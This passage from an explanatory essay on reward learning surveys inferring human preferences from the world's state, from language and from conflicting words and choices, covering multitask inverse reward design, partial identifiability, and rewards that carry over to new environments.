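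A much simpler method, which just rewards resemblance to the snapshot, did better on the running-backwards task. It scored 12,443 from one snapshot, compared with 5,730 for the full algorithm and 13,361 for a system trained on the true reward. But the simpler method couldn't learn to balance the cheetah or keep a pendulum upright.

The obvious worry is that the world is not as people want it. Lindner and colleagues point out that Bob's room may be messy only because he is too busy to clean it. On the TalkRL podcast, host Robin Chauhan asked Shah about hunger and traffic accidents. Shah replied that a robot that could see the whole world would notice the trucks and cargo ships that carry food, and infer that people care about food along with other things. If it assumed that people are noisily rational, it might also infer that Western countries care only a little about hunger elsewhere. Shah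 thought this was maybe not what we want the robot to learn, but was accurate judging by those countries' actions rather than their words.

This answer works when a bad situation reflects people's priorities, but not when they fail to do what they want, as the student with the television does. The method also misses preferences that nobody had to act on. For example, people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there. Shah and colleagues thought such gaps might matter for more capable systems.

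### Preferences from language

Shah saw what people say as an obvious source of information about their preferences, but in 2019 he called natural language "notoriously hard to work with". Language models have since made it much easier to use. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) starts from a written description of an objective, has a language model label preferences on the person's behalf, and fits a reward function to those labels. This reward function was closer to the true reward than one produced directly by a language model in nearly all settings, with the exception of a traffic task. However, the method needs many more calls to the language model.

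Unstated preferences are harder for models to learn. In *LifeSim* (2026), which simulates users over long periods, AI assistants handled explicit intentions well even after long conversations. They did much worse on implicit intentions, and worse still as the history grew.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that a preference has changed. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct frameworks, but never says so. An assistant that answers her next question in the Socratic style correctly remembers her old preference but misses the change. The assistant that keeps collecting dollars after they lose their value has the same problem.

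The benchmark has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. Every question has five possible answers, and where a preference has changed, one of them matches the old preference. The best of 25 frontier models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated answer more often than if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers.

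Li and colleagues gave two of the newest models only the relevant conversations, and this didn't help. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. So the models could use the information when it was stated, but did not infer it from the conversations.

The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered incorrectly without the conversation history. A life event also doesn't determine a new preference. Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and found that only 17.5% of the events they had planned led to large changes in several related preferences. An assistant that hears only about a new job would often do best to ask, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow.

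Hints are sometimes enough to infer a preference, though. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that people and a small language model could both accurately infer implicit preferences from the conversations in its benchmark when the test was designed to be easy.

### When Alice's words and choices conflict

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies what a system should infer when the rewards it has learned from two sources conflict. In the paper's example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, which is healthy, but she almost always eats cake. Perhaps she mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation. The system has misinterpreted either her words or her choices, and it can't determine which.

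The standard way to combine two independent pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods:

p(*θ* | words, choices) ∝ p(*θ*) × p(words | *θ*) × p(choices | *θ*).

This works if both models of Alice are right. Suppose instead that each model is confident and one is wrong, and that the system starts with three equally likely hypotheses:

| What Alice wants | Likelihood of her words | Likelihood of her choices | Product | Final probability |
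|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1/6 |
| Cake | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1/6 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 2/3 |

The system concludes that Alice probably wants neither, even though this explains both her words and her choices badly. It rejects each of the better hypotheses because each has a tiny likelihood under one of the models.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore wanted the system to fall back on a broader spread of rewards. The spread still has to be useful to a system that acts while it learns, since nobody wants a household robot that must find out how to paint the walls before it will bake a cake. They gave four desiderata:

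1. Each source may be wrong about a few features, so the spread should include every mixture that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other.
2. It should include rewards that make intermediate trade-offs between features.
3. Where the two original rewards lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the spread should lead to it too. If both favour washing dishes with soap, the robot needn't ask about soap.
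4. The behaviours that the two originals favour should be about equally common in the spread.

Their example of an intermediate trade-off is booking a flight. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which gives weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past choices favour cheap flights, which gives −9 and −1. The table shows how these rewards score the four available flights, along with two rewards that lie between them:

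| Weights (cost, time) | $1, 9 h | $2, 5 h | $6, 2 h | $9, 1 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −9 (her words) | −82 | −47 | −24 | **−18** |
| −9, −1 (her choices) | **−18** | −23 | −56 | −82 |
| −5, −5 (the average) | −50 | **−35** | −40 | −50 |
| −1, −2 | −19 | −12 | **−10** | −11 |

If the assistant averages the two sources, it books the $2 flight and has no reason to doubt that choice. If it keeps all four rewards, it has good reason to ask Alice before booking, because each reward is highest for a different flight.

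### Multitask inverse reward design

The method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose is called multitask inverse reward design (MIRD). Like IRD, it treats each original reward as a guide to good behaviour in the training environment. It generates each reward in the spread as follows:

1. Draw a random number *b* between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of behaviours in which a share *b* comes from optimizing one original reward and the rest comes from optimizing the other.
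3. Use IRL to find a single reward that would explain the whole set.

If *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> are the average feature totals that the two original rewards lead to, every reward in the spread leads to α*F*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − α)*F*<sub>2</sub> for some α between 0 and 1. Following any of these rewards is therefore at least as good, by Alice's true reward, as following the worse of the two originals. A variant called MIRD-IF simulates behaviour from all the mixtures in the first desideratum, not just from the two originals.

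Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared both versions with five simpler methods. They distinguished three forms of the third desideratum. The strong form preserves agreement about any single feature. The medium form applies only when the two originals lead to the same behaviour overall, and the weak form applies only when all the mixtures do.

| Method | Includes mixtures | Intermediate trade-offs | Preserves agreement | Balanced |
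|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the rewards | No | No | Medium | No |
| Gaussian spread around the average | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weighted averages of the originals | No | No | Medium | Roughly |
| Weighted averages of the mixtures | Yes | Yes | Weak | Roughly |
| The mixtures, equally likely | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |
| MIRD | No | No | Strong | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

No method meets every desideratum in full, and plain MIRD doesn't provide the intermediate trade-offs that the flight example calls for.

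The researchers also tested the methods in a toy kitchen. A robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and it can't undo any of these steps. It plans with a penalty for actions that destroy option value. In one test, one reward strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. With MIRD, the robot made dough, since neither original reward would lead it to make pasta. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, because Alice might want pasta if both sources were wrong about her favourite. The better choice depends on how far one trusts the sources.

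When both rewards favoured cake, the robot made it under every method except the Gaussian one, because the Gaussian spread included rewards that penalized cake. In another test, one reward favoured toast and the other favoured cake more weakly. Adding the rewards always led to toast. The robot was best at making dough and stopping there under the two versions of MIRD, but it sometimes did nothing.

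These results do more to clarify the problem than to solve it. The methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that someone has already listed, an assumption Shah had rejected for more powerful systems. Each sample also requires a full run of IRL, which could take too much computation outside a toy environment. The researchers also didn't test whether the spreads help a system choose which questions to ask, which is the problem in the flight example.

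### When more sources help

Combining sources is easier when each is merely incomplete. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a data source as a function that turns the true reward into data. A source cannot distinguish two rewards if they would produce the same data. Source *X* is no more ambiguous than source *Y* if *X* can distinguish every pair of rewards that *Y* can.

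They prove that if neither source is at least as informative as the other in this sense, using both leaves strictly less ambiguity about the reward than using either alone. For example, one source might show whether someone prefers tea to coffee, and another whether they prefer coffee to water, so each can distinguish rewards that the other can't. But a source that shows only the person's favourite drink adds nothing to one that already gives a full ranking.

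The theorem assumes unlimited data and correct models of how people produce it. Under those assumptions, Alice's words and choices could not contradict each other, because her true reward would fit both. Skalse and colleagues also note that most common data sources seem to have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment. They suggest collecting data in several environments may help more.

### Asking the user

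Shah's simpler proposal was to detect conflicts, show them to the user and trust the user's answer. He was particularly excited about this line of research because it seemed unexplored and researchers could start on it straight away.

Some recent systems do something similar. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), a person chooses between two options, then affirms or edits statements of what the system would infer from that choice. If the system inferred that Alice prefers cake, she could correct it immediately. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) can tell people which feature it is unsure about, such as how it should behave around a laptop, before asking them to compare possible movements.

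But Alice's answer is also speech, and her speech may be the misleading source. If she said "toast" to impress her friends, she may say it again when the assistant asks. Asking works better when the conflict comes from the assistant's misunderstanding, or when Alice hadn't noticed she was contradicting herself.

Shah didn't expect his proposal to work for superintelligent systems. When a reader asked why, he said that some contradictions in people's preferences would probably involve things too hard for people to understand. Asking people to resolve such a contradiction wouldn't reliably produce the right answer. Amplified oversight might help by having other AI systems explain the contradiction, but people would then depend on those explanations.

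### Rewards in new environments

As in the boat race, rewards that lead to the same behaviour in training can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. This doesn't matter for a robot that will bake cakes only in the kitchen where it learned. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues think that a range of rewards meant for use in a new environment must include the true one.

Even a small change in the environment can make an incorrect reward misleading. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a green light half the time and a red light half the time, and that either outcome is worth 1 to the user. A reward of 101 for green and −99 for red has the same average, so demonstrations can't distinguish the two rewards. If the button in the new environment produces red 60% of the time, pressing it is still worth 1 to the user, but its value under the incorrect reward is 0.4 × 101 − 0.6 × 99 = −19.

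Skalse and colleagues prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large. For any true reward, there is another that looks identical in training but assigns arbitrary values to every action whose effects have changed. The result holds for any data that depends only on the long-run value of actions, including the behaviour of perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational people. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome. Comparisons can avoid the problem with the button, because a person can compare a green light with a red one directly. But even unlimited comparisons give no information about steps that were impossible in training.

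Shah shared the strong intuition that a reward function should take less information to specify than a full policy, and so should be easier to infer, which he saw as a reason for hope. For example, the rule for winning at chess is short, while a list of the best move in every position would be enormous. He noted that the intuition doesn't hold if one measures complexity by the shortest program, as Armstrong and Mindermann did. Even so, he was less optimistic about this line of research because function approximators such as neural networks generally extrapolate badly, and a network may fit all its training data without finding the short rule.

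Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, was an early attempt to learn rewards that transfer to new environments. One network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the system's, while the system learns to make the two harder to tell apart. The network estimates a state's reward separately from the value of where that state leads, so that only the reward carries over. This is an attempt to separate ends from means, which Marklund and colleagues later showed can go badly wrong. As far as Shah knew in 2019, adversarial IRL had had limited success.

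Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use language to tell a network what it should ignore. Their robot arm learns to hand over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Someone might demonstrate a path that avoids the laptop and say only "Stay away". A language model compares that path with the shortest one, works out what the person meant, and marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. During training, the researchers add random noise to each irrelevant number and penalize the network if its reward changes:

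total loss = IRL loss + *λ* × (average change in reward from irrelevant noise).

They use a penalty instead of deleting the numbers the language model marks as irrelevant, because it sometimes marks a useful one by mistake. In simulation and on a real robot, their method did up to 15% better than earlier methods that combine demonstrations with language, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

This is real progress on spurious correlations, but the mug, table, laptop and person were present throughout, so the robot had to generalize to new preferences and arrangements more than to a new kind of environment. The method also treats words and demonstrations as complementary, so it doesn't address cases where they conflict. And it relies on the language model to identify what matters, which is easy for a laptop and a mug of coffee but would be harder in a situation unlike those in the model's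 training data.
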